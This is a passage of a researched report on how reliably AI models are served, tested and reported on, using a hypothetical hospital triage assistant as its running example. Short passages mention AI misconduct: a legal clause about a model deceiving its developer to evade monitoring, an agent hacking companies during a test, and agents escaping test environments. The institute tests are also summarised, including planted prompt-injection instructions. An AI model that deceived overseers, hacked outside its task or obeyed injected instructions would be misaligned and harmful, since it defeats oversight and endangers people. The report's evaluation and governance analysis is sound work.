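Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls in the correct format. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. It equals twice the number of requests on which both call a tool, divided by the two services' total calls. If Moonshot makes 2,000 calls and a host makes 1,900, with 1,500 on the same requests, the similarity is 3,000 / 3,900, or 77 per cent.

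Repeated runs on Moonshot's own service don't fully agree, because the model's answers are partly random. For the Kimi K2 Thinking model, agreement averaged 76 per cent, so Moonshot accepts anything above 73. Some of the results from 15 November 2025 follow.

| Host of Kimi K2 Thinking | Tool calls | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,958 | 100% | Reference |
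| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% | Acceptable |
| SiliconFlow | 2,119 | 98.96% | Acceptable |
| Google Vertex | 1,945 | 85.76% | Acceptable |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.63% | Acceptable |
| Novita | 1,778 | 96.46% | 72.22% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.05% | 68.10% |

Chutes' copy called a tool on more than nine in ten requests, while Moonshot's did so on about half. A host's score for one model is a poor guide to its score for another. On the same day, for example, DeepInfra had 100 per cent schema accuracy on an older Kimi model and 86.91 per cent on this one.

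Moonshot has since changed its method, so its results don't show a clean trend for each host. Other evidence suggests that hosts improve after a launch. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) shows that the spread of scores for gpt-oss-120b had narrowed considerably by September 2025. Fireworks AI, a host, reports in *The Benchmark Gap* that it matched Moonshot's own service on the tests for a later model, Kimi K2.5. But differences between hosts return with each new model, and OpenRouter finds that they are largest in launch week, when demand is also highest.

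Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, introduced a broader set of six checks covering settings, reading text in images, other visual tasks, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. Moonshot also promised to give hosts early access to models and to maintain a public leaderboard.

Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, and it scores trigger similarity against its own service. A host whose copy of the model made different but equally sensible decisions would score lower. The format check is fairer, but a model could pass it and still order a blood test for the wrong patient.

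### Anthropic's three faults

Developers can also have trouble serving their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains why its Claude models gave worse answers that summer. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and runs it on three families of chips.

| Fault | Models | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
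| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix began on 4 September and reached Anthropic's platforms and Vertex by 16 September; Bedrock was still waiting |
| Servers produced stray characters, such as Thai in English answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet |
| A software bug sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |

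The first fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex. The other two faults didn't affect either outside platform, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of requests they affected.

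Averages understate what some customers experienced. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. If the triage assistant had used Sonnet 4, one hospital could have received several poor responses in an afternoon while another received none.

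Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The tests were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users began complaining in early August, but the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems customers use.

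A second case followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes in its products. On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort. On 26 March, a faulty update made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. On 16 April, the company introduced a new system prompt that required short answers, which made the model worse at programming. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

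The interface that other companies use to build on Claude was unaffected, so an evaluation through it would have found no problem. Anthropic's initial tests of the shorter prompt also found none, but scores on one test in a later, broader set fell by 3 per cent.

### Checking which model a host is running

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that needs only a host's answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and measures how similar the answers are, position by position. The distance between the two sets is:

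*average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the host's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets*

If the averages are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.28, the distance is 0.08. Two identical models would have a distance near zero. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and see how often a distance that large appears.

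In trials with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically caught compression or watermarking 77.4 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on four of Meta's Llama models at nine hosting companies in summer 2024. Of 31 combinations of model and host, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter answers. Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose models all passed. The paper discloses this.

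A different model isn't necessarily a worse one. Across hosts, the measured distance was only moderately related to differences in programming accuracy.

A dishonest host could also try to evade the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes hosts recognising test questions and answering them with the genuine model, or using a cheaper model for a random share of requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore requires a test to resist evasion, as well as to be accurate and need few queries.

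Model substitution is harder to detect because honest hosts use different settings. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) looks for individual answers that would be surprising from the claimed model at any normal setting. An unusual setting shifts all of a host's answers together, while a substitute model produces scattered odd ones. Other tests calibrated to tolerate the same range of settings had no power to detect a host that swapped the model on 10 per cent of 200 requests.

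It is unclear how often hosts cheat. Clark believes none of OpenRouter's hosts has ever intentionally reduced quality, though OpenRouter does business with them. The documented faults at Azure and Anthropic were mistakes.

The triage firm has no trusted copy of its proprietary model, but it could save the host's answers from the day of its own evaluation and compare later answers with them. This would reveal a change, but not whether the host was running the right model to begin with.

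### How much retesting a buyer needs

Suppose 95 per cent of a model's tool calls succeed on one host and 90 per cent on another. With *n* calls to each, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / *n* + 0.90 × 0.10 / *n*)

With 2,000 calls to each host, the standard error of the difference is 0.83 percentage points, so the 5-point gap is about six standard errors and almost certainly real. With 100 calls to each host, the standard error is 3.7 points and the gap is about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good hosts would differ by at least that much by chance nearly one time in five.

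A buyer needs roughly 430 calls to each host for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual threshold of about two standard errors. It needs more than 8,000 calls to each host to tell 95 per cent from 94. Buyers should therefore decide how small a drop would matter before they pay for a test, and should ignore small gaps in published rankings. For example, two hosts with schema accuracies of 95.95 and 95.74 per cent on Moonshot's test are indistinguishable.

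Detecting intermittent faults also takes large samples. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server at random, a test of 100 requests has a 45 per cent chance of missing the fault.

The triage firm needs far fewer cases because it can compare scores for the same patients. Suppose a patient's score normally varies by about 0.02 between runs. If the firm rescores 25 old records, a general drop of 0.04 is about seven standard errors. A daily check at the two-standard-error threshold would raise a false alarm about every three weeks, so the firm should use a threshold of three standard errors, which would raise about one false alarm a year. It should also run a larger test before launch and after any announced change.

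### Faults that arise between components

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (March 2026), Neumann and Singh argue that evaluators should study how components affect one another along the supply chain. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a crisis response, and the employee's passing complaint ends up in a formal report.

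Neumann and Singh's evidence is a brief survey of research on auditing language models. They find that most audits examine either a model and its separate parts or a finished application from the outside. The first kind can miss interactions, and the second may detect a bad result without finding its cause. They ran no experiment and don't estimate how often cascades cause harm.

Anthropic's accounts give two examples. A workaround for another problem had hidden the bug that discarded likely words until engineers removed the workaround. The instruction to write shorter answers caused problems in combination with other prompt changes.

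Testing every combination is impractical because four companies with three versions each could produce 81 systems. It makes more sense to test the combination in use, which is enough to protect patients, and to change one part at a time when the results get worse. The triage firm could make such changes only if the host still offered the previous version.

### Remedies and hosts' objections

**Pinned versions.** A host could promise to keep a fixed version available until a stated date. Many such promises would cover only the weights, but a useful one would also cover precision, templates and serving software. An unchanged name is not enough, since Sonnet 4 kept its name throughout Anthropic's faults. Hosts can reasonably object that old software ties up machines and may have security holes, so they would need an exception for urgent repairs.

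**Notice of changes.** A warning would have helped the triage firm, but Anthropic couldn't have announced bugs it hadn't found, and it considered the 29 August change routine. Customers still need tests to catch accidental changes, because vendors can give notice only of deliberate ones.

A developer can publish conformance tests for every host to run, as Moonshot does and OpenAI does for gpt-oss. Moonshot's full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, or 240 chip-hours. A host that served 100 similar models and ran the full set on each after weekly software updates would need about 143 chips running tests continuously. It could use fewer chips by running the full set at launch and a shorter one after each update.

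Fireworks objects to Moonshot's requirement that hosts reject certain settings chosen by customers. It uses Moonshot's recommended settings as defaults but lets developers change them. This approach seems reasonable if the host records the settings used for each test result.

Publishing the results puts pressure on weak hosts. OpenRouter now shows scores for each host on its public model pages, and it has wanted hosts to see full results before publication so that they can respond or fix problems. It also now sends fewer tool requests to hosts with unusually poor results, which cut errors on two models from about 8 per cent of calls to about 1 per cent.

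**Hardware-backed proof.** Protected chips could sign a fingerprint of the weights and software behind each answer, so the triage firm wouldn't have to rely on the host to report a change. The host would have to use suitable chips and show customers how often it changed its systems. Purely cryptographic proofs are much slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

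A signed fingerprint wouldn't have exposed Anthropic's word-selection bug, which came from software that the company had deliberately installed.

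## Joint tests by national AI institutes: whether different testers get the same result

Two laboratories can test the same model on the same host and report different scores, because each chooses its own prompts, settings and way of marking the answers. Joint tests by government AI institutes provide some of the best evidence on how much these choices matter.

### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

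The American member is a centre within NIST, the US standards institute. It was called CAISI until 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) uses its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Three joint exercises

The network's first joint test, in November 2024, used one of Meta's Llama models. The second, in February 2025, checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second test, and six other members took part, according to Australia's Department of Industry in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

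The third exercise, in 2025, was the largest and covered AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants. The US was not among them, although one part of the exercise used American test code.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as applying for a social security number under a fake identity. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. To pass, an agent had to refuse the harmful request or do the harmless task without obeying the planted instruction.

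Model A, a large closed model, passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language. Model B, a smaller open one, passed between 14 and 35 per cent.

These ranges don't show that the institutes disagreed. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, once per model and language, and the other institutes marked the results in languages their staff knew. A gap between two languages could come from the model, the translation, the people marking or chance. For example, Model A passed 57.1 per cent of tasks in English and 47.4 per cent in Farsi. With 156 tasks in each language, that gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

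The same set of results can be reported as two different pass rates. The report's Farsi chapter gives Model A's English pass rate as 57.1 per cent, while the French chapter gives it as 60 per cent. The chapters might have used different rules for counting tasks that nobody could mark, since 89 passes are 57.1 per cent of 156 tasks but 60 per cent of 148.

The UK led the cybersecurity tests, working with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They gave two open models, E and F, hacking puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. They used 79 puzzles from the Intercode collection and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The institutes agreed on a standard set-up, then each varied different settings. The exercise therefore measured how much each setting affects the results, more than how closely three independent testers agree.

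The network does not seem to have run a fourth exercise across all its members by early December 2026, but some members have tested in pairs. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly evaluated the hacking abilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a joint test by the Korean and Singaporean institutes of whether agents could do customer service and office work without leaking data.

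### How testers reach different scores

**Translation.** In Farsi, the agents often failed to run the translated tools. Canada's institute, which handled Farsi, found that agents resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. It suspected the agents were less able to follow instructions in Farsi. If so, a more capable model could get a worse safety score.

Model F solved 56.5 per cent of the Intercode puzzles with the standard prompt and 50.8 per cent with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave an example. But when Seah and colleagues analysed all the variations together, they found no significant effect from prompts.

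**Tools and token budgets.** Taking away one tool also had little effect on scores, because the agents found other ways to do the same thing. But these workarounds used many more tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). Without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and about 120-fold for Model F. A tester with a tight token limit would probably have seen scores fall.

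Neither model gained much from having more than a million tokens per attempt, and Model F solved over half the Intercode puzzles with 125,000. Testers who allowed 2.5 million and 5 million tokens would have reported nearly the same score, but one who allowed only a few thousand could have missed most of what the models could do. Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may make better use of extra tokens.

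Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was the only setting with a significant effect on success. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried many more approaches, but its average Intercode score fell by about 39 per cent. Model F hardly changed, probably because its other settings ruled out unlikely words. The report's list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models.

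In ten attempts at each Intercode puzzle, Model E had both successes and failures on 49 per cent of the puzzles, and Model F on 57 per cent. A tester who counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds will therefore report a much higher score than one who averages the attempts.

The triage assistant could have the same problem. Suppose a patient's urgency score averages 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. A single run has about a 16 per cent chance of reaching the 0.70 cut-off. If a laboratory runs the assistant ten times and counts a success when at least one run reaches the cut-off, the chance is about 82 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the first is the relevant one for the hospital because it scores each patient only once.

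One Intercode puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of missing files, timeouts and similar faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failures and 13 per cent of Model E's. A laboratory that repaired these faults without saying so would get higher scores on what looked like the same test.

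Two language models marked the fraud and leakage tasks alongside people. Depending on the language, Model C disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and Model D on 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually more lenient. For example, some passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question.

These errors can cancel out. In Farsi, Model D was mostly too lenient on fraud, but on leaks it was slightly more often too strict than too lenient. A model like this could produce roughly the right overall pass rate while misjudging many individual cases.

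Developers often train models on internet text, which can include published test questions. Two institutes that use the same public questions might then agree closely on a score that mostly reflects what the model has memorized. Agreement between testers is good evidence that their methods are consistent, but it doesn't prove that the test measures the right thing.

### What a report must contain

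In July 2026, the network (NAAIMES) published its first guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. A companion article on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), *What information should AI evaluators share?*, covers what to publish. A report on the triage assistant that followed their advice would look like this.

| Item | What the laboratory would write |
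|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out how often the assistant puts urgent patients above the cut-off |
| System tested | Model version, host, any known serving details such as precision, system prompt and cut-off |
| Test material | Number, dates, languages and source of the patient records, and whether anyone has published them |
| Settings | Temperature, token limit, tools, and whether safety filters were on |
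| Scoring | One run per patient, compared with the judgement of two senior doctors |
| Result | Share of urgent patients found, with a confidence interval |
| Limits | Broken or excluded cases, and kinds of patient missing from the records |
| Interests | Who paid for the test, and any ties to the software firm or its suppliers |

The confidence interval shows how much the score might vary with a different set of similar questions. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. A second laboratory that found 87 per cent would have no reason to think it had tested a better model.

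NAAIMES also wants evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, the exact version of the test code, and a record of the settings they tried and rejected. If they adjust prompts to get the best performance from a model, they should do so on one set of questions and report the score on another. As a rough starting point, the guide suggests reserving 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the final score.

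Holding back some questions for scoring prevents testers from tuning a prompt to them, but it leaves small tests with too few questions for a precise score. If a laboratory with 100 questions held back 25 and the model answered 21 of them correctly, the score would be 84 per cent with a confidence interval of roughly 65 to 94 per cent, which is too wide for most comparisons.

Some details should stay private. ISED advises against publishing successful attack methods, dangerous test material or complete sets of questions, but suggests sharing some of this material with developers or trusted government bodies. In the triage case, the laboratory could publish its scoring rules and the mix of patients without releasing patient records.

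### Guidance and shared software

The network's guide builds on AI 800-2, a draft that NIST released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton argued that evaluators should make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. Reliability matters in triage, where an assistant could be accurate on average and still give the same patient different scores.

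NAAIMES says more about when testers should use identical methods. They should always mark answers the same way, but whether they should use the same prompts depends on the question. A tester should give every model the hospital's existing prompt if the question is which model works best with it, but should look for the prompt that best suits each model if the question is the most that model can do. Two competent laboratories could therefore follow the guide and get different scores because they were answering different questions.

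NIST has since moved on to other parts of the problem. Its February report on statistics, AI 800-3, shows how to estimate uncertainty more precisely with a generalised linear mixed model, using results from 22 AI models on three tests. In November it published a draft on studies of how much AI helps people do a task, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February.

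ISO and IEC are writing a series of standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119. One part adapts their general software-testing standards to AI. Those general standards mainly cover how to plan, carry out and document tests. A laboratory could follow them and still have to decide how many attempts to allow.

Shared software settles more of the details. The UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer of the same name) run tests and record the results. For the cybersecurity exercise, the UK suggested code that translated messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard forms, which makes logs from different models easier to compare. But everyone who uses the same test code also gets the same bugs, including the wrong file name.

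There is less agreement on the form of the final report. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) records that participants supported report templates but couldn't agree on how flexible they should be. Requiring a few fields and making the rest optional seems the best compromise, since every evaluation has a model version and a number of attempts, but only some involve patients.

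### Testing finished applications

Most of this guidance is about models, but a hospital buys an application. Singapore AISI argues that tests of a finished system should match its setting and users.

For the Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications in several industries, including healthcare and finance. For each application, the organisation and its tester had to agree on which risks mattered and how to measure them.

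The testers found that deciding what to test took considerable effort and that suitable test data rarely existed beforehand. They often needed to examine steps inside an application as well as its final output. They also found language models useful as graders, provided that people checked the models' judgements.

This supports testing the whole triage assistant on realistic patients, with access to the intermediate scores. But the pilot is weak evidence about whether testers agree, because it wasn't designed to have several firms test the same application independently. Its participants also volunteered, so they were probably more willing than most vendors to open their systems.

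### Standard tests and training to the test

A standard test lets buyers compare products and makes it harder for a vendor to report only the tests that went well. For a small firm, it is also cheaper than designing its own test. But once developers know the questions, they can train their models on them. A test also stops distinguishing between models when they all score near the top. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming.

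NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme runs models on data that developers can't see. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the programme started with image analysis. NIST cautioned against reading too much into the early results, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST has also drafted a method for organisations to build their own evaluations. ANSI (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests.

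Secret test questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. A test customised for one hospital can match its needs closely, but the results are difficult to compare with those from other tests. A reasonable compromise would be to standardise the scoring rules and the report, replace the questions regularly, and let a second institute inspect them in private. The hospital would still need a test on its own patients.

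### Whether institutes accept each other's results

Network members share methods and code and sometimes test together, but no institute seems to have promised to accept another's result instead of running its own test. The network has nothing like the arrangement under which accreditation bodies treat each other's certificates as equivalent. Its founding mission statement mentions sharing relevant research results "as appropriate" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes).

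The British and American institutes have good reasons to be cautious about sharing information with the network. They work with developers and may hold information that would help attackers or competitors. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that they should share some kinds of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. National interests also differ, and NIST (2026) said in February that its centre would continue to advocate for American interests in the network.

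UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. It would also help if two institutes independently ran the same private test on the same model, then published both scores and every setting. If their scores matched across several models, a third institute would have a much better reason to rely on either institute's results.

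## Incident reporting rules: what counts, who reports and on which form

Even a well-designed test misses some faults, which people discover only when an AI system fails in use. Hospitals, software firms and model developers can learn from one another's failures if they describe them in comparable ways. But laws differ on which failures companies must report, and the main reporting forms collect different information.

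### The main reporting laws

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Model developer | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not clearly covered |
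| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in urgent cases | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | One kind covered |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Frontier developer | New York State | 72 hours, from the start of 2027 | Same as California |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | Illegal content | Service provider | The relevant authorities | No fixed number of days | Harm not required |

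The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

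California's definition is much narrower. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a July review of reporting rules, forms and databases, list its four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
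- A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Only the deception clause covers events that haven't yet harmed anyone. None of the four clauses would cover a patient who waited too long because of a low urgency score.

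New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version referred to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars of damage. Illinois has passed SB 315, which has essentially the same definition as California's and a 72-hour deadline, also from the start of 2027.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met this definition. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

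Article 55 is also uncertain, because the AI Act defines "serious incident" for AI systems but not for the models inside them. Non-binding Commission guidelines include cybersecurity breaches in the term. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the break-in reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

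In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 14 of China's 2023 interim measures requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. A wrong urgency score isn't illegal content, so this rule wouldn't help the hospital either. China's national guidelines also set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*.

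The EU and American rules all require a provider or developer to report incidents. A company that only hosts someone else's model has no duty to report under any of them, although it may hold the most useful logs.

### The Commission's unfinished guidance

The AI Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. According to the European Commission's consultation page, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. It still listed the guidance as in preparation when it proposed the Digital Omnibus. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

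The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has made the starting date harder to work out. It postpones the three sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. Article 73 is in another part of the Act, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Providers therefore probably don't have to report yet, and the final guidance should confirm this.

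Because the Act exempts unchanged designs already on sale, a triage assistant sold to private hospitals in 2027 could harm a patient in 2029 without anyone having to report it under Article 73.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents. Under the guidance, an AI system causes a harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without the incident or malfunction, even when a person made the final decision. One example is a system that wrongly rates a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.

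DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of vague or undefined terms in the Act's definition. The draft still has several blanks, including one where an example about medical devices should go.

### Who would report the triage incident

Suppose the high-risk duties have begun and the patient with chest pain needs a longer hospital stay because of the two-hour wait. Under the draft guidance, a longer stay can count as serious harm.

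The hospital must tell the software firm immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours, and must also inform the authorities. If the firm doesn't answer within 24 hours, the hospital takes over the firm's reporting duties. Otherwise the firm has up to 15 days to report. The draft counts those days from when the firm learns of the incident, but the Act refers to when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. If the hospital was slow to tell the firm, the two readings could produce different deadlines.

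The firm must also investigate, but it may not alter the assistant in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. The draft lists configuration changes as possible alterations, so a firm that wants to lower the cut-off immediately to protect other patients should send a short first report before making the change. The host has no such duty under Article 73. Unless its contract with the firm prevents this, it could restore the old precision and overwrite its logs before the firm asks for them.

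The assistant is probably a medical device. If so, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, and the patient's injury falls under medical device law. This spares the firm a duplicate report, but the authorities that supervise AI might never hear about a fault in a model that banks and schools also use.

### The OECD framework

In February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework that any country can use for mandatory or voluntary incident reports. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from two incident databases, a product-recall portal and an OECD system for classifying AI. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 others, for a total of 29.

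Seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- the AI system's relationship to it
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the companies that developed or used it are optional. A patient or journalist may not know these details, so making them mandatory could discourage useful reports. But a report with only the mandatory fields might not identify the system. Regulators can make more fields mandatory, and should start with the system's name and version for reports from companies.

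The severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster". A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the framework covers near misses.

Criterion 24 covers incidents in which several AI systems interact. The person reporting ticks a box and adds a short explanation. This might be enough if the triage assistant sent a wrong score to one other system, such as an agent that assigns beds. With five systems, an investigator would also need each system's version and operator and the order of events, but the framework has no separate fields for these.

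The triage fault itself might not fit criterion 24, because it arose from a lower-precision model and an unchanged cut-off, and a cut-off isn't an AI system. The firm could instead tick criterion 22, for incidents linked to the model, if it knew the host had changed the model.

### The Commission's templates and the AI Incident Database

The European Commission has two templates for reporting serious incidents. The draft from September 2025 is for high-risk systems under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. The other is for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It follows the reporting commitment in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission released it on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that submitting a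 report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies less reluctant to report.

Sidhu and colleagues compare the Commission's approach with the OECD's. The Commission asks for the incident's start, end and detection dates, and identifies the product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. It asks open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause for a final report. The OECD asks for more detail about how people were using the system, and offers a list of possible causes from the start. Sidhu and colleagues cite the general-purpose template for the Commission's fields, but the serial numbers and firmware versions suggest that at least some fields come from the high-risk template.

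The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports of alleged harms and "near harms" from anyone. Editors review each submission and label some incidents in detail. One labelling system has 70 criteria and another has 18, but editors haven't applied any system to the whole database.

A regulator can demand more information after receiving a report, while the database's editors mostly depend on what people choose to make public. An engineer at another hospital can read the database, but reports to a regulator may stay confidential. The triage incident would probably appear in the database only if the hospital, the patient or a journalist publicised it.

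### One incident on two forms

Suppose the assistant falls outside medical device law and the software firm fills in both the OECD form and the Commission's high-risk form. The Commission's column shows the fields that Sidhu and colleagues describe.

| Information | OECD | Commission | What the firm can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Title and description | What went wrong | A patient with chest pain scored 0.68, missed the 0.70 cut-off and waited two hours |
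| Dates | First known occurrence | Start, end and detection | Harm and detection on Tuesday; start of the fault unknown |
| Product | Name and version | EU database number, serial or batch number, software version | All known for the assistant; exact release of the model unknown |
| Companies | Developer and deployer | Identified mainly through the product | The firm and the hospital; the model developer if the host has named it |
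| Cause | Choices such as "direct cause" or "contributing factor" | Likely cause, in the firm's own words | Scores fell by about 0.04 for unknown reasons |
| People affected | Groups such as consumers or the general public | Mainly users | One patient, though the nurse was the user |
| Reproducing the fault | Steps, if known | Later investigation | The firm can rescore the patient today but not with Monday's model |

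The firm could copy its description of the event from one form to the other. The dates are harder to match because the Commission doesn't define "end", which could mean when the host restored the old precision or when the patient recovered. The fields for people affected also conflict, because a narrow count of users would include the nurse but not the patient.

Both forms lack the model's release, the start of the fault and its cause because the host has the logs. Each form could have a field for "information held by another company", with that company's name and the date the firm asked for it. The regulator would then know whom to ask.

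The hospital might file an OECD report too, since anyone can. It would know more about the patient and less about the software, and it might choose a different cause. One OECD example of overreliance is a doctor accepting a diagnosis tool's wrong suggestion. Following that example, the hospital might select "overreliance" because its nurses trusted the score, while the firm selected "contributing factor". Someone searching a database could easily take the two reports for separate incidents.

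### What monitoring misses

A company can report only the incidents it notices. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents they analysed in cloud services that run generative AI.

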